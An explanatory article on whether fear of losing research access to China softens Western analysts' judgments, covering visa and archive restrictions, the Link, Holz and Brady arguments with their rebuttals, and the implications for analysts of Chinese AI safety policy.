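# Access Dependence and Self-Censorship Among Western Analysts of Chinese Policy

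## What access to China means and who needs it

Foreign researchers who study China get much of their material from people and institutions inside the country. *Access* means anything a researcher needs from China that somebody there can refuse, including visas from consulates, invitations from universities, files from archives, database logins from companies, interviews with officials, and partnerships with Chinese institutions. *Access dependence* is the degree to which an analyst's work or career would suffer without access.

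China specialists have argued for decades about whether the fear of losing access changes what they write. The argument has appeared in print since at least 2002, when the literary scholar Perry Link published an essay on it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later hosted a debate on the question. Its announcement, *Self-Censorship Among China Hands* (2018), described one camp that believes many American experts adjust their work to stay in good standing in China, and another that rejects the charge.

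Most of that argument concerns professors. A newer group of analysts explains Chinese policy on artificial intelligence to foreign audiences, and some of them need the same visas and conversations. Researchers have surveyed China scholars in some detail, but there is little direct evidence about the AI analysts, so much of what can be said about them is inferred from research on the scholars.

### Who can refuse what

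Americans who want to do research in China must apply for a visa at a consulate. Short academic visits often require an F visa, for which the traveller needs an invitation letter from a Chinese host, according to the US-China Education Trust's *Resource Hub for U.S. Academic Travel to China* (2026), a practical guide for scholars and students. Citizens of 49 other countries, including Britain, Canada and most of Europe, can enter for up to 30 days without a visa. On 1 December 2026 the Foreign Ministry announced that this policy would continue until the end of 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China extends visa-free policy to end-2028* (2026). The waiver covers exchange visits but not work, formal study or news reporting, and border officers check the purpose of travel on arrival, according to City News Service's *China Extends Visa-Free Entry for 49 Countries Through 2028*. A German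 professor can therefore attend a workshop in Shanghai without a visa but still needs one for a semester of archival work.

Consulates often refuse without saying so. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex 2019) includes accounts from people whose applications never produced a visa. One scholar, applying to attend a conference that the authorities had approved, mentioned a short side trip on the form. Consular staff phoned the scholar, the conference host and the prospective host for the side trip, and the visa did not come in time. Since 15 September 2026, applicants who conceal information or make false statements have also risked a ban of one to five years. Previously, according to the US-China Education Trust, the usual outcome was a rejection. The change presumably makes it riskier to describe a sensitive project in bland terms on the form, though it is not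 yet clear how strictly consulates will apply the rule.

A host institution that invites a researcher can also withdraw its help. A day after one of Greitens and Truex's respondents got into an archive, the dean of the host institution called a meeting and explained that access was "inconvenient" and would end. A man whose job nobody disclosed was also in the room. An invitation doesn't guarantee safety either. In June 2026 the authorities in Kunming detained a US citizen on suspicion of espionage and endangering national security. The detainee, who studies Myanmar, had travelled at the invitation of a Chinese academic institution. The US-China Education Trust notes that such detentions remain rare.

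Chinese archives can also refuse access themselves. Under measures that took effect in 1990, a foreigner needed both an introduction from the relevant Chinese authorities and the archive's agreement, according to a Wilson Center publication. In practice, access varies widely. A researcher writing in War on the Rocks tried four municipal archives. Three required only a passport and a letter from a Chinese institution. At the fourth, staff did not let the researcher see the catalogue, ran the keyword searches themselves and then refused the request for 16 documents. In late 2025 the archives in Xiamen turned away a historian who had a letter of introduction and local institutional backing, on the ground that the historian was not a Chinese citizen, according to the Royal Historical Society's *When it comes to archival research, nationality and nation-state matter*. Archivists rarely mention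 politics when they refuse. They typically told Greitens and Truex's respondents that staff were digitizing the material. Historians cited by VOA say digitization has itself let censors heavily redact local government files.

A database company that cuts off foreign users may not have made the decision itself. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an academic portal, holds more than 90 per cent of the scholarly publications that appear in China, by an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). On 1 April 2023 it suspended full-text downloads abroad of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. Librarians protested to the company, but the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) traces the suspension to new requirements from the Cyberspace Administration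 of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had been investigating CNKI on the ground that it held sensitive information about, among other things, the development of core technologies, a description that could include AI, the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reported. The suspension hurt because the portal had replaced trips to mainland libraries, a historian told Semafor for *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study*. The University of California's digital library reportedly had its access back by April 2024. Access to company registers also tightened in April 2023, when Qichacha, a source for several US government reports, began asking users for a Chinese phone number, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

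Individuals can also refuse interviews, whether or not anyone has warned them against talking. In *Researching China in Hard Times* (January 2024), Truex relays anecdotal reports that a researcher's Western affiliation can be enough to make a potential interviewee decline, and that people who do talk say less than they would have a decade earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision* attributes the reluctance partly to fear of government scrutiny and partly to anti-American feeling. A researcher usually cannot tell which of these led someone to decline, or whether the person was just busy.

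Some of these permissions have tightened while others have loosened. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (2026) describes a significant contraction in access after an era of expansion. Yet the US-China Education Trust also reports that visas for Americans have become easier to get since 2023, with less paperwork and walk-in appointments. A researcher may reach Beijing more easily than before but find fewer people there willing to talk.

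Losing access hurts some researchers more than others. A historian whose book rests on one provincial archive depends heavily on access. A political scientist who collects government documents from public websites depends on it much less, but is still exposed if the websites close to foreign users. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* observes that people who work with Chinese databases have always known that Beijing might cut them off. Some researchers plan for this, and one of Greitens and Truex's respondents tells graduate students to design projects that also draw on sources in Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the United States or Europe. Career stage also matters, because a lost field trip can ruin a dissertation but might only delay a tenured professor's next book. A scholar whom China has barred for good may feel there is nothing left to lose, but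 one whose last visa came late still has a reason to be careful.

### Four behaviours under one word

*Self-censorship* means withholding or altering what one would otherwise say, for fear of a penalty to oneself or to others. In a September 2018 editorial, the Washington Post attributed the silence of leading China experts to fear of being denied visas, upsetting university administrators or harming Chinese colleagues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2018) quoted the editorial and asked for the evidence. A scholar who keeps quiet to protect colleagues has a rather different motive from one who wants to keep a visa, though the definition covers both.

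To distinguish the behaviours, suppose China adopts a regulation requiring companies to test large AI models for dangerous behaviour before release, and an analyst in Boston plans to write a report on it.

**Topic avoidance** is dropping a sensitive subject or never starting on it. For example, an analyst learns that AI model testers spend most of their time checking whether models give politically unwelcome answers. She could write a good report about this, but she writes about technical standards instead, so there is no softened text for anyone to find.

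**Softer wording** keeps the finding but makes it vague. She wrote in her notes that the regulator has no staff to check the companies' test results, but published that enforcement capacity is still developing.

An analyst goes further when she **changes her conclusions**. She writes in her draft that companies can ignore the regulation without consequence, then calls it a serious constraint on them in the published version, although she has seen no new evidence.

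**Source protection** is leaving out material to keep people in China from harm. For example, an official might tell an analyst over dinner that his ministry struck out a clause on *loss of control*, the risk that advanced AI systems act outside human control. Only a handful of people knew about the clause, so she omits the story because it could identify him.

*Softening* is the broader term for stating a judgment more favourably than the analyst's own evidence supports. Changing a conclusion in this way always counts as softening. Softer wording counts only when it leaves readers with a better opinion of the regulation than the analyst has, so plain tact does not count. Some of the scholars who wrote to Greitens and Truex said they chose their words carefully at conferences in China but that this did not affect their published research.

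Two cases are hard to classify under this scheme. The first is source protection, which many scholars object to calling self-censorship because they consider it a basic duty of anyone who interviews people living under an authoritarian government. The second is that some professors publish critical findings in journals but decline to write op-eds about them. Colleagues may see this as cowardice, or may think the professor simply does not consider op-eds part of the job.

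The behaviours can be hard to tell apart from outside. The Boston report does not mention the deleted clause. The analyst may never have heard of it, may have been shielding the official, or may have wanted to be invited back.

### Why the question matters for AI

China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, so the precautions that Chinese developers take, or fail to take, affect people everywhere. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, shows how much understanding Chinese policy in this area depends on close reading. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a call for AI *anquan* may refer to catastrophic accidents, hacking or the control of political content. In July 2024 the Communist Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan found the clause alongside disasters, food and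 drug safety and biosecurity, apart from a section on online content. This placement suggested that the clause referred to large-scale threats to the public. He also checked the official commentaries. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but did not explicitly refer to the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily* came much closer to doing so. He concluded that the evidence was mixed.

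An analyst slightly more or less sympathetic to China could have described that differently without getting any facts wrong, and few readers would have noticed. Chinese policy has changed since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, but someone still has to judge how much such a warning matters in Beijing.

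Few people outside China seem able to make that judgment, although the evidence is indirect. The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading guide for newcomers, assumes that most of its audience does not read Chinese easily. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter of translations, told the McKinsey Global Institute that when he began his research at Oxford he found many Chinese texts on AI that few Western analysts had digested. *China-related AI safety and governance*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes coordination on AI safety between China and the West as a subfield that a newcomer could help pioneer. Truex complains more generally that "China experts" have proliferated in American policy circles, and that many of them have no training in Mandarin and have never been to China.

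Governments have diplomats and intelligence services, but they also draw on outside analysts. The Loop's *Lost in translation* argues for this practice because independent experts have no elections to win or security clearance to keep, so they can question official orthodoxy. Some of their work is nearly ready for official use. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, for example, reviews Chinese institutions that could serve as counterparts to other governments' AI safety institutes and recommends topics to raise with each. It is hard to document how often officials act on such papers, but if they do, any softening or exaggeration in the analysis would reach them too.

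### The people who do the reading

University China scholars publish in journals, and many have built their careers on years of fieldwork. Some study AI as one of several policy areas. Rogier Creemers, a lecturer in modern Chinese studies at Leiden University, commented on translated Chinese documents about AI risk for CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*.

Western think tanks, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), work largely from Chinese texts. Carnegie's China AI Initiative, which Sheehan co-directs, combines Chinese-language sources with fieldwork and data. Analysts in Washington can read a regulation on a public website as long as the site stays open to foreign users, but they cannot do fieldwork from there.

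Other analysts learn about China by meeting people. Some take part in *unofficial dialogues*, which diplomats often call Track 2, where experts from two countries meet without formally representing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023, and their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a joint statement on red lines for AI development. Large conferences offer less formal opportunities to meet. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, an analyst describes going from one policy forum to the next at an AI fair in China. Anyone who works this way needs Chinese counterparts who are willing to meet.

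Concordia AI is the best known of the organizations in this field that publish in English from inside China. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, its chief executive introduced it as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. It publishes a newsletter and a report on the state of AI safety in China, and its staff also do diplomatic work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Kwan Yee Ng* describes a Concordia AI manager who handles Track 2 dialogues on AI and helped to write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which is supported by 30 countries. Losing access would put the daily operations of an organization with its office in Beijing at risk, a greater loss than a visiting scholar's cancelled trip.

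## The case that fear of losing access softens judgments

The best-known image for this argument comes from Perry Link's 2002 essay, *China: The Anaconda in the Chandelier*. Link, then a professor at Princeton, first published it in the New York Review of Books, and ChinaFile hosts the full text. Most of the essay is about censorship inside China. Its claim about foreign scholars takes up only a few paragraphs and draws on its account of how the Communist Party controls Chinese writers.

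### Why vague rules silence more people

Link writes that the Chinese party leaves writers and editors to judge for themselves how explicit to be. It never issued a list of forbidden phrases like those in Soviet censors' handbooks. Writers and editors know that people who misjudge can lose their jobs or go to prison. Link compares the Party to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier that almost never moves, though the people underneath still adjust what they do.

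His main example is the arrest of two sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, during research trips to China in 2001. The authorities accused them of spying and of collecting "internal" documents. But many other scholars collected internal documents without trouble, and some of these documents were on sale in bookshops. Outsiders could not tell what Gao and Li had done differently.

Link thinks the authorities leave such charges vague on purpose, because a vague charge deters many more people than a precise one. If the police had named the document behind Gao's arrest, a Chinese scholar in America who read the news and had never handled that document could have carried on as before. Because they didn't, the offence might be anything, including whatever she is working on now, so she pulls back.

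A vague rule also makes each analyst avoid more than a clear one would. In the 1980s, during the campaign against "spiritual pollution", officials punished some people with long hair but not others whose hair was just as long. Nobody could tell how long was too long, or what else might be punished, so the only safe course was to be careful about everything.

Link lists two more advantages, which matter more to the police than to scholars abroad. First, a prisoner who hasn't heard the charge may confess to things the interrogators didn't know. When Li asked why he was under arrest, his captors told him he knew the reason himself. Second, a ban that many people break, such as the one on collecting internal materials, gives officials a legal pretext to arrest whomever they like.

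### How the argument reaches foreign scholars

Link starts with Chinese people who live abroad and go home to visit. Police invite some of them for a "chat", ask whether they would like to come back, and tell them to keep quiet about the conversation. Link had heard a dozen or so such stories from friends. Many more people become cautious just from hearing about the threats. After the 2001 arrests, one young professor cancelled a research trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She had no idea what might cause trouble, though she didn't think her topic would.

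Link says scholars without Chinese backgrounds react similarly. In 1999, when the Falun Gong spiritual movement was in the news, a major American news organization asked one of the country's top scholars in a relevant field for a television interview. He declined because he didn't want to lose his fieldwork in China. No official had threatened him, but he knew that foreigners who displease the authorities can lose access.

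Over time the caution turns into habit. Link reports that he himself found it harder than it should have been to contradict anything Beijing calls a "fundamental principle". He also noticed that among China specialists the phrase "Taiwan independence" had taken on negative connotations. After enough years, he argues, a scholar stops seeing the taboo as political and comes to think of breaking it as culturally insensitive.

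The Falun Gong story is the most useful evidence here because it includes a definite decision and a motive. But the scholar is unnamed, so readers can't check the story, and turning down a television interview doesn't show that his published work changed. Link also says that a record number of overseas Chinese scholars probably cancelled trips in the summer of 2001, but he calls this a surmise. He concedes that the effect is hard to measure, partly because scholars dislike admitting to it and partly because they may not notice it themselves. If scholars can soften their work without knowing it, their denials prove little. This is also a problem for Link's argument, because nothing a scholar says about herself could then count against it.

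In Taipei in September 2024, Link repeated that the authorities keep the red line vague on purpose, because people who know less censor themselves more, the Taipei Times reported. In a 2025 interview with The Wire China, he stood by the metaphor from his 2002 essay but said the mechanism now exists more inside China than outside it. People there have grown so used to the threat, he said, that a dissenter's relatives are among the first to scold him. This revision matters when applying the essay to Western analysts today, though Link did not say that foreigners had stopped feeling the pressure.

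### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a scholar values continued access to China at 100 and publishing one critical paragraph at 3. If publishing adds a probability *p* of losing access, her expected loss is *p* × 100. She does better to cut the paragraph if she believes *p* is more than 3 per cent, so she might cut it even when she is 96 per cent sure that publishing it would not affect her access.

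Suppose there are twenty such scholars, each working on a different subject. The authorities object to critical paragraphs on just one of the subjects, and they withdraw access from 80 per cent of the people who publish them. If the authorities announce the subject, nineteen scholars know they are safe. Otherwise, as far as each scholar knows, there is a one-in-twenty chance that hers is the forbidden subject, and so a 4 per cent chance that she will lose access if she publishes a critical paragraph.

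| | Chance seen by the scholar on the forbidden subject | Chance seen by each of the others | Scholars who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject announced | 80% | 0% | 1 |
| Subject kept secret | 4% | 4% | 20 |

The authorities are no harsher in the second row than in the first, but secrecy raises the perceived chance for nineteen people from zero to above the threshold, which is Link's point about frightening more people.

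By the same arithmetic, vagueness would fail with fifty subjects instead of twenty, because each scholar's risk would fall to 1.6 per cent and everyone would publish, including the one scholar whom the authorities wanted to stop. A scholar with low access dependence, who values access at only 30, would publish even with twenty subjects, because her threshold is 10 per cent. But if one of the other scholars fears that a Chinese colleague would suffer along with her, and counts that as another 100, her threshold drops to 1.5 per cent and she stays silent even with fifty subjects.

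Real scholars don't know any of these probabilities, so they estimate them from the cases they have heard about. The authorities seem to count on this. The Diplomat's *Visas as Anti-Access Weapons* (2012) describes a policy of refusing entry to some people and trusting that others will hear about it. A scholar who overestimates the danger is also unlikely to find out, because she never publishes the paragraph that would have proved harmless.

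The 3 in the example is only what the paragraph is worth to the scholar. It may be worth far more to readers, but she doesn't bear their loss if she leaves it out. She loses little from each omission, and she could make many over a career. Some people value saying what they think so highly that they would publish at almost any risk, and probably few people calculate like this at all.

### The cases people had heard about

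In July 1996 Link flew to Beijing to visit a Princeton language programme, and police stopped him at the border. He has not been able to enter mainland China since. He said in Taipei that the authorities never told him why, and both the reason and the timing remain unclear. The ban may have been punishment for helping the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi reach the US Embassy after the 1989 massacre, but Kinkley (2025), in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a review of Link's collected essays, points out that Link had crossed the border between 1989 and 1996.

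Link's exclusion affected people who had done nothing to offend China. He told The Wire China that he had become a "poster boy" for what happens to people who criticize the Party. One of his first-year Chinese students won a summer internship with Human Rights Watch in Washington and asked him whether taking it would put her on a blacklist. Link told her that an internship was not nearly serious enough, but she turned it down a few days later. She was avoiding a sensitive topic at the start of a possible career, and a survey of established China scholars would not include her if she left the field.

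Some of the other Americans who worked on *The Tiananmen Papers* (2001), a collection of internal documents on how the 1989 massacre came about, lost their visas because of it. One of them asked why. According to Link, an official replied that he could not help because he was unable to guarantee that the applicant would offer "certain apologies" for taking part. Link considers such a specific demand unusual. He thinks the authorities make one when they want a particular result, in this case for one of the book's own supporters to discredit it.

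Greitens and Truex describe these visa refusals and the blacklisting of scholars who contributed to an edited volume on Xinjiang, in China's far west, as cases that many in the field know about. China severely restricted entry for James Millward, a Xinjiang scholar at Georgetown University, for more than a decade, according to The New Republic's *America's Elite Universities Are Censoring Themselves on China*. In ChinaFile's *Banned in China*, however, Jonathan Mirsky, a journalist and former China academic whom the authorities also banned, calls lasting bans on foreign writers very rare. Under this argument, even a few bans can soften judgments if analysts hear about them and can't tell what caused them.

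Two later cases involved researchers outside universities. In December 2018 Chinese authorities detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked as an analyst for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization. Canada had arrested a senior Huawei executive nine days earlier at the request of the United States. China held Kovrig for more than 1,000 days and released him in September 2021, when the executive was also free to go home. Many scholars took his detention as a warning, but it is weak evidence that fear of losing access softens judgments. If China detained him because of a diplomatic quarrel, milder reports would not have protected him. Fear of a similar detention also gives analysts a reason to stay away from China, and those who stay away have less reason to be careful in print.

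The sanctions of March 2021 had more to do with what people publish. After the European Union penalized Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, China sanctioned ten Europeans and four organizations, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a large think tank in Berlin. The Foreign Ministry accused those on the list of spreading lies and disinformation. It banned the individuals from entering China and restricted the organizations' dealings with the country. When a whole institute can lose access, an analyst has to consider whether a paragraph could endanger her colleagues' access, and her director has reason to worry about the draft.

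Link describes an international investment firm giving in to that kind of pressure. One of its analysts had written a report on a Chinese state oil company, and officials considered the report too negative and demanded an apology. Two of the firm's executives travelled to Beijing to apologise and took the unhappy analyst along. Link asks whether the analyst would write the truth as he saw it the next time, but offers no evidence either way.

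None of these people worked on AI safety. The closest case is MERICS, whose staff also write about Chinese technology policy, including AI. The sanctions suggest that an AI policy analyst at a think tank could lose access because of what a colleague writes about human rights, but they don't show whether any such analyst has written more cautiously as a result.

### Why a late visa may constrain more than a ban

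Greitens and Truex suggest that a limited visa refusal may constrain a scholar more than a long ban does. In the illustration, a permanently banned scholar has already lost the 100, so she gains from publishing any paragraph she values. Another scholar used to put the risk of a critical paragraph at 1 per cent, but she raised her estimate to 5 per cent after her last visa arrived, without explanation, a week too late for a conference. She still has nearly all of the 100 to lose, and her estimate is now just above the threshold at which publishing the paragraph stops being worthwhile.

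A ban can free an analyst to speak, as it did Link. In Taipei he quoted a Chinese saying that dead pigs are not afraid of boiling water, and he told The Wire China that the fear of getting onto the blacklist controls people. A ban may even help a critic's reputation. Another article in The Wire China describes a "dissident bump", in which the Party's disapproval convinces Americans that a critic must be worth hearing.

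The consulates' habit of not formally refusing visas may add to the effect. An applicant can then reapply without declaring a previous refusal, as one of Greitens and Truex's respondents noted, so she has some reason to hope for a visa and to avoid giving offense. The request for apologies over *The Tiananmen Papers* had a similar effect, because it gave someone with a serious visa problem reason to think she might regain access.

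Millward's experience shows that the resulting behaviour can be mild. At a conference in China, a translator removed a reference to Xi Jinping's foreign policy from his paper, and he let the change stand. He told The New Republic that he saw this as translating for a particular audience and compared it to being polite in someone's house, though he admitted that it sounded like a euphemism. The incident is not evidence of what he publishes in English. No one appears to have tested the idea in the obvious way, by comparing scholars' writing before and after a visa delay.

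### Holz's accusation

In *Have China Scholars All Been Bought?* (2007), Carsten Holz, an economist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, made a broader and much ruder charge. He wrote that academics who study China, himself included, habitually please the Party, often without being aware of it, and that all their incentives encourage this. They need Chinese collaborators to collect data, and those collaborators run surveys that contain only politically acceptable questions. Foreigners who have spent years learning the language can't apply that knowledge to another country.

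Holz's most convincing evidence is his own experience. He recalls that on one research trip, a local Party committee lent him a car and sent along a Party cadre and a government official. They took him to enterprise managers who, he presumes, gave all the right answers. He found himself working entirely within his hosts' way of thinking. The project seems to be the only one he never completed, so even this example offers no softened publication to examine.

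The rest of the article is mostly a list of things that Holz says economists overlook. One is a 2006 circular in Shaanxi province that required the Party cell in every state-owned enterprise to take part in all major decisions. He complains that scholars who write about inequality ignore a claim that 2,932 of China's 3,220 richest citizens were children of high-level officials. But those scholars may not have heard of the figure or may not believe it, and Holz's source for it was an article in a Hong Kong newspaper. He also says that scholars who wrote of the Tiananmen "massacre" in 1989 later adopted the Party's word, "incident". Counting the two words in journals year by year would test this, but he gives no count.

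Critics objected to Holz's "we", and he answered them on his website that July. He defended the word as a generalization that fits the field as a whole. He said that on inequality it covered himself and every study he had read, probably about twenty. He agreed that textbooks describe much of the Party's control over the government, and narrowed his complaint to their failure to explain what that control means in practice.

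One of Holz's critics supplied better evidence for his case than he had. This scholar ran surveys with Chinese colleagues who did not want to ask respondents about party affiliation. The team would push as far as they could and then back off, because they preferred a survey without the question to no survey at all. Holz replied that researchers who back off tend to forget, when they write up the results, what they may be missing. He added that even a survey that does ask can mislead. If Party membership brings business success, but the people who owe their success to the Party hide their membership, the survey records them as successful non-members. A statistical test may then find no effect of membership, and the researcher reports in good faith that the Party makes little difference. The published judgment is wrong in a direction that the Party might like, even though nobody softened it.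 Dropping the question is a constraint that the researchers accepted, and it becomes softening only if they know about the gap and don't report it.

### How officials manage foreign friends

Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist in New Zealand, studied the Chinese officials who handle foreigners. In *Treat Insiders and Outsiders Differently* (2000), she wrote that Chinese leaders speak to outsiders of "friendship" but that their internal documents show a deliberate strategy for controlling foreigners' presence and activities. The system is called *waishi*, or foreign affairs, and covers tourism, trade and propaganda as well as diplomacy.

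Brady came to the subject while researching Rewi Alley, a New Zealander who lived in China for decades and promoted it abroad. In 1996 she found a classified book for the officials who carry out *waishi* policy. She then realized that "friend of China" was a political classification, in her words "almost a job description" (University of Canterbury, *Book gives rare insight into Chinese foreign affairs*, 2004). According to *Led by the nose*, Mirsky's 2004 review of her book, the manuals tell officials how to behave in front of foreign guests and to report everything the guests say and ask. Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political terms, describes the friendship as dependent on accommodating China's core interests.

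The manuals are good evidence of what officials intended, since officials wrote them for one another. Brady spent nine years searching libraries and bookshops, mostly for restricted material, and interviewed people in seven countries, though she says she can't always reveal where a document came from. A manual can't show how well its instructions worked. Her statement that any foreigner who deals with Chinese officials is a "victim" of the system goes further than the documents do.

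The clearest examples of softened judgments are old. Mirsky toured China in 1972 with a group of American academics. A worker in Canton told him that the comfortable flat the group had just visited was a fake, and showed him the poor one where the worker's family really lived. Some of Mirsky's companions told him off for going out alone, and others said that complaining back home would strengthen American imperialism. By his count, ten of the twelve went home as propagandists. But many of them were evidently sympathetic to the revolution, so access was not their only reason for keeping quiet. The same is true of Edgar Snow, the American journalist who made Mao famous. Brady read his private papers and concluded that he knew the Party was using him and went along with it anyway.

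Chinese officials still court foreign scholars, though differently. *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists* (Hope, 2025) reports that Xi Jinping wrote to young China specialists at a conference in Beijing in November 2025 and urged them to become "ambassadors" between civilizations. A month earlier, the Party secretary of Shanghai had told academics from more than 50 countries and territories to explain Chinese modernization to the world. State media quoted participants who praised China and criticized the West, though they may well have held those views before they were invited.

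### The accusation in public

Until 2018 the argument stayed mostly among specialists. That September a Washington Post editorial brought it to a general audience, calling the problem "an insidious kind of censorship that stunts the debate", in a passage quoted by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The same month the journalist Isaac Stone Fish declared an "epidemic of self-censorship" at American universities. His article, which the German Marshall Fund republished as *The Other Political Correctness*, drew on more than 100 interviews. Interviews on that scale can establish that the worry is widespread, but they can't show what share of scholars act on it, because a journalist looks for people with a story to tell. In its announcement that October, CSIS described the debate up to then as based on anecdotes and personal testimony.

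Outsiders can occasionally see topic avoidance happen. In April 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that a special issue of The China Quarterly on China's west had fallen apart because of self-censorship, according to MCLC's *China Studies between Censorship and Self-censorship*. Readers found out only because the articles were already under way, and there would have been no collapse to report if the same contributors had declined at the outset.

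Softer wording is harder to detect, but one scholar described his own to The Wire China. He avoids the word "collapse" when he writes about China because it is so sensitive, and prefers "unraveling". He said that describing a process is a lot safer than predicting an event, by which he may have meant that it protects his access or that it lowers his risk of being wrong. Gordon Chang, an American lawyer who had worked with businesses in China, left his law practice to write *The Coming Collapse of China*. He told Link in 2001 that investment banks published bland and overly optimistic analyses of an economy that Westerners described very differently in private. Chang was more candid than the bankers, but China has not collapsed, so the more cautious word would have been more accurate.

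## The case that the charge is overstated

The accusations of 2018 angered many China scholars. *Academic Freedom and China*, from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), reports that Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, listed colleagues such as Margaret Roberts, who wrote a book on Chinese internet censorship, and dared critics on Twitter to "tell me the field is craven". On 28 September, five days after making the accusation in an editorial, the Washington Post ran a reply by the Xinjiang historian James Millward titled "There is no epidemic of self-censorship on China".

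The written comments that Greitens and Truex collected in their 2018 survey contain the fullest statement of the defence. Few respondents denied that self-censorship exists, and most agreed that it is a problem in the field, though a significant number said they didn't do it themselves. The respondents disagreed with the accusers about why scholars keep quiet and whether published findings suffer.

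Truex also dislikes the term "self-censorship." On The China Project's podcast *Is there really an epidemic of self-censorship among China scholars?*, he asked why people don't simply call it censorship, since a government is applying the pressure and the term blames the victim. On a panel with Truex, published as the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *A conversation about staying engaged, managing risk, and speaking the truth* (2021), Eva Pils, a law professor at King's College London, wanted to keep the term because scholars in democracies do have choices. The choice of term affects who gets the blame, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether something is missing from a report.

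### Silence that protects other people

Many respondents said that scholars keep quiet mainly to protect people in China. One wrote that keeping informants safe mattered more than never self-censoring. Another had stopped trying to visit Xinjiang because the trip could endanger people there, and asked whether that counted as self-censorship. Universities require some of this caution. Andrew Nathan, who chairs a research ethics board at Columbia, told The New Republic that he would probably reject a student's plan to interview dissidents in China.

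Truex called this "good research ethics" in an interview for The College Fix's *China scholars agree ‘self-censorship is a problem in the China field.’* Rachelle Peterson of the National Association of Scholars, a conservative group, agreed in the same article that researchers must protect the people they interview. She added that they must also describe China accurately.

The best-documented case is the China Quarterly special issue that collapsed in 2018. The three scholars at the centre of it later described what happened in ASAA's *Censorship and Sinology in the Era of Chinese Neo-Authoritarianism*. Matthew Erie and Agnieszka Joniak-Lüthi had withdrawn their papers, partly because they worried about the safety of research participants. They also thought the papers overlapped and didn't belong in a journal devoted to China. James Leibold, who had written the proposal, was upset and didn't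 believe the issue would endanger anyone. In 2019 all three published their papers in other journals, on surveillance in Xinjiang, Islamophobia and sharia, and road-building and environmental damage in Xinjiang. The collapse therefore did not keep these topics out of print. A comparison of the early drafts with the published articles would show whether any findings changed.

It is hard to tell from the withdrawal alone whether these authors were protecting others or themselves, because either motive could explain it. Their fieldwork is more revealing. Joniak-Lüthi moved her research to eastern Kyrgyzstan because her presence in Xinjiang exposed people to police harassment. Erie ended a field trip early for a similar reason, although the police were harassing him too. Both gave up access, which scholars who cared only about access would not have done.

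There are other situations in which the two motives recommend different things:

| Situation | A scholar protecting people in China | A scholar protecting her own access |
|---|---|---|
| Her finding rests on public documents | Publishes it | May stay silent |
| An official's remark supports a critical conclusion | Publishes the conclusion and omits the remark | Softens the conclusion too |
| China bans her permanently | Still omits the remark | Publishes what she held back |
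| Her visits put informants at risk | Stops visiting | Keeps visiting |

Officials can punish a foreign scholar's Chinese colleagues for an article that used none of them as sources, so even someone working from public documents may have people to protect. Greitens and Truex found that the authorities warned a scholar's colleague about the scholar's work more often than they warned the scholar directly. They think officials make foreigners cautious partly by making them worry about friends. When this works, scholars who want to protect their colleagues leave out the same things as scholars who are frightened.

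Teng Biao, a Chinese human rights lawyer who now lives in the United States, said on the 2021 panel that silence is necessary when speaking would put a third person in great danger. But he thinks many scholars exaggerate the consequences and give up work on subjects that are not very sensitive. Outsiders seldom know enough about the danger to judge whether a scholar's silence is necessary, and the scholar may not either.

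People can also use source protection as a pretext. In 2014 Jennifer Ruth, a film professor at Portland State University, was about to publish an article criticizing a joint degree programme with China. In the AAUP article, she says two administrators told her it might jeopardize contracts they expected to sign that week. When she said this was no reason to withdraw it, they asked for the first time whether she was endangering a man she had called "Professor X" to hide his identity. She asked them whether the article was unethical, and they admitted that it wasn't.

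### Different words for different audiences

Scholars can be careful in China without changing what they publish abroad. One respondent advised colleagues that if something might make trouble for their collaborators, they should publish it in an English-language journal instead of in Chinese. If scholars follow this advice, readers abroad still get the work in full.

Millward's career provides a partial test of the charge. He had contributed to a 2004 book on Xinjiang whose authors then had trouble getting visas. In *Being Blacklisted by China, And What Can Be Learned from It*, Millward (2011) recounts that the Chinese ambassador asked him for a letter explaining the situation. In autumn 2006 he wrote two pages, saying among other things that he did not advocate a separate Uyghur state, which he says was his real opinion. He got a visa in 2007 but was refused in 2008 and 2009.

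Millward kept challenging the Chinese government in print. His 2006 study disputed its claim that Uyghur unrest came from international Islamist networks. In a 2010 article, he argued that official propaganda and restrictions on the media had contributed to the violence around the 2009 riots in Urumqi. He received another visa a few months after that article. By his own account, he wrote a conciliatory letter to an ambassador while publishing work more sensitive than the chapters that had got him into trouble.

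Millward concluded that foreign scholars could publish in English-language academic venues without worrying about visas. He believed the authorities had objected more to how the 2004 book came about than to its content. The editor had approached the Chinese embassy at the start, without asking the contributors. A draft later reached the security services, and a Chinese scholar reportedly denounced it to them as separatist. Even someone who hadn't written for the book but was named in the introduction ran into difficulties.

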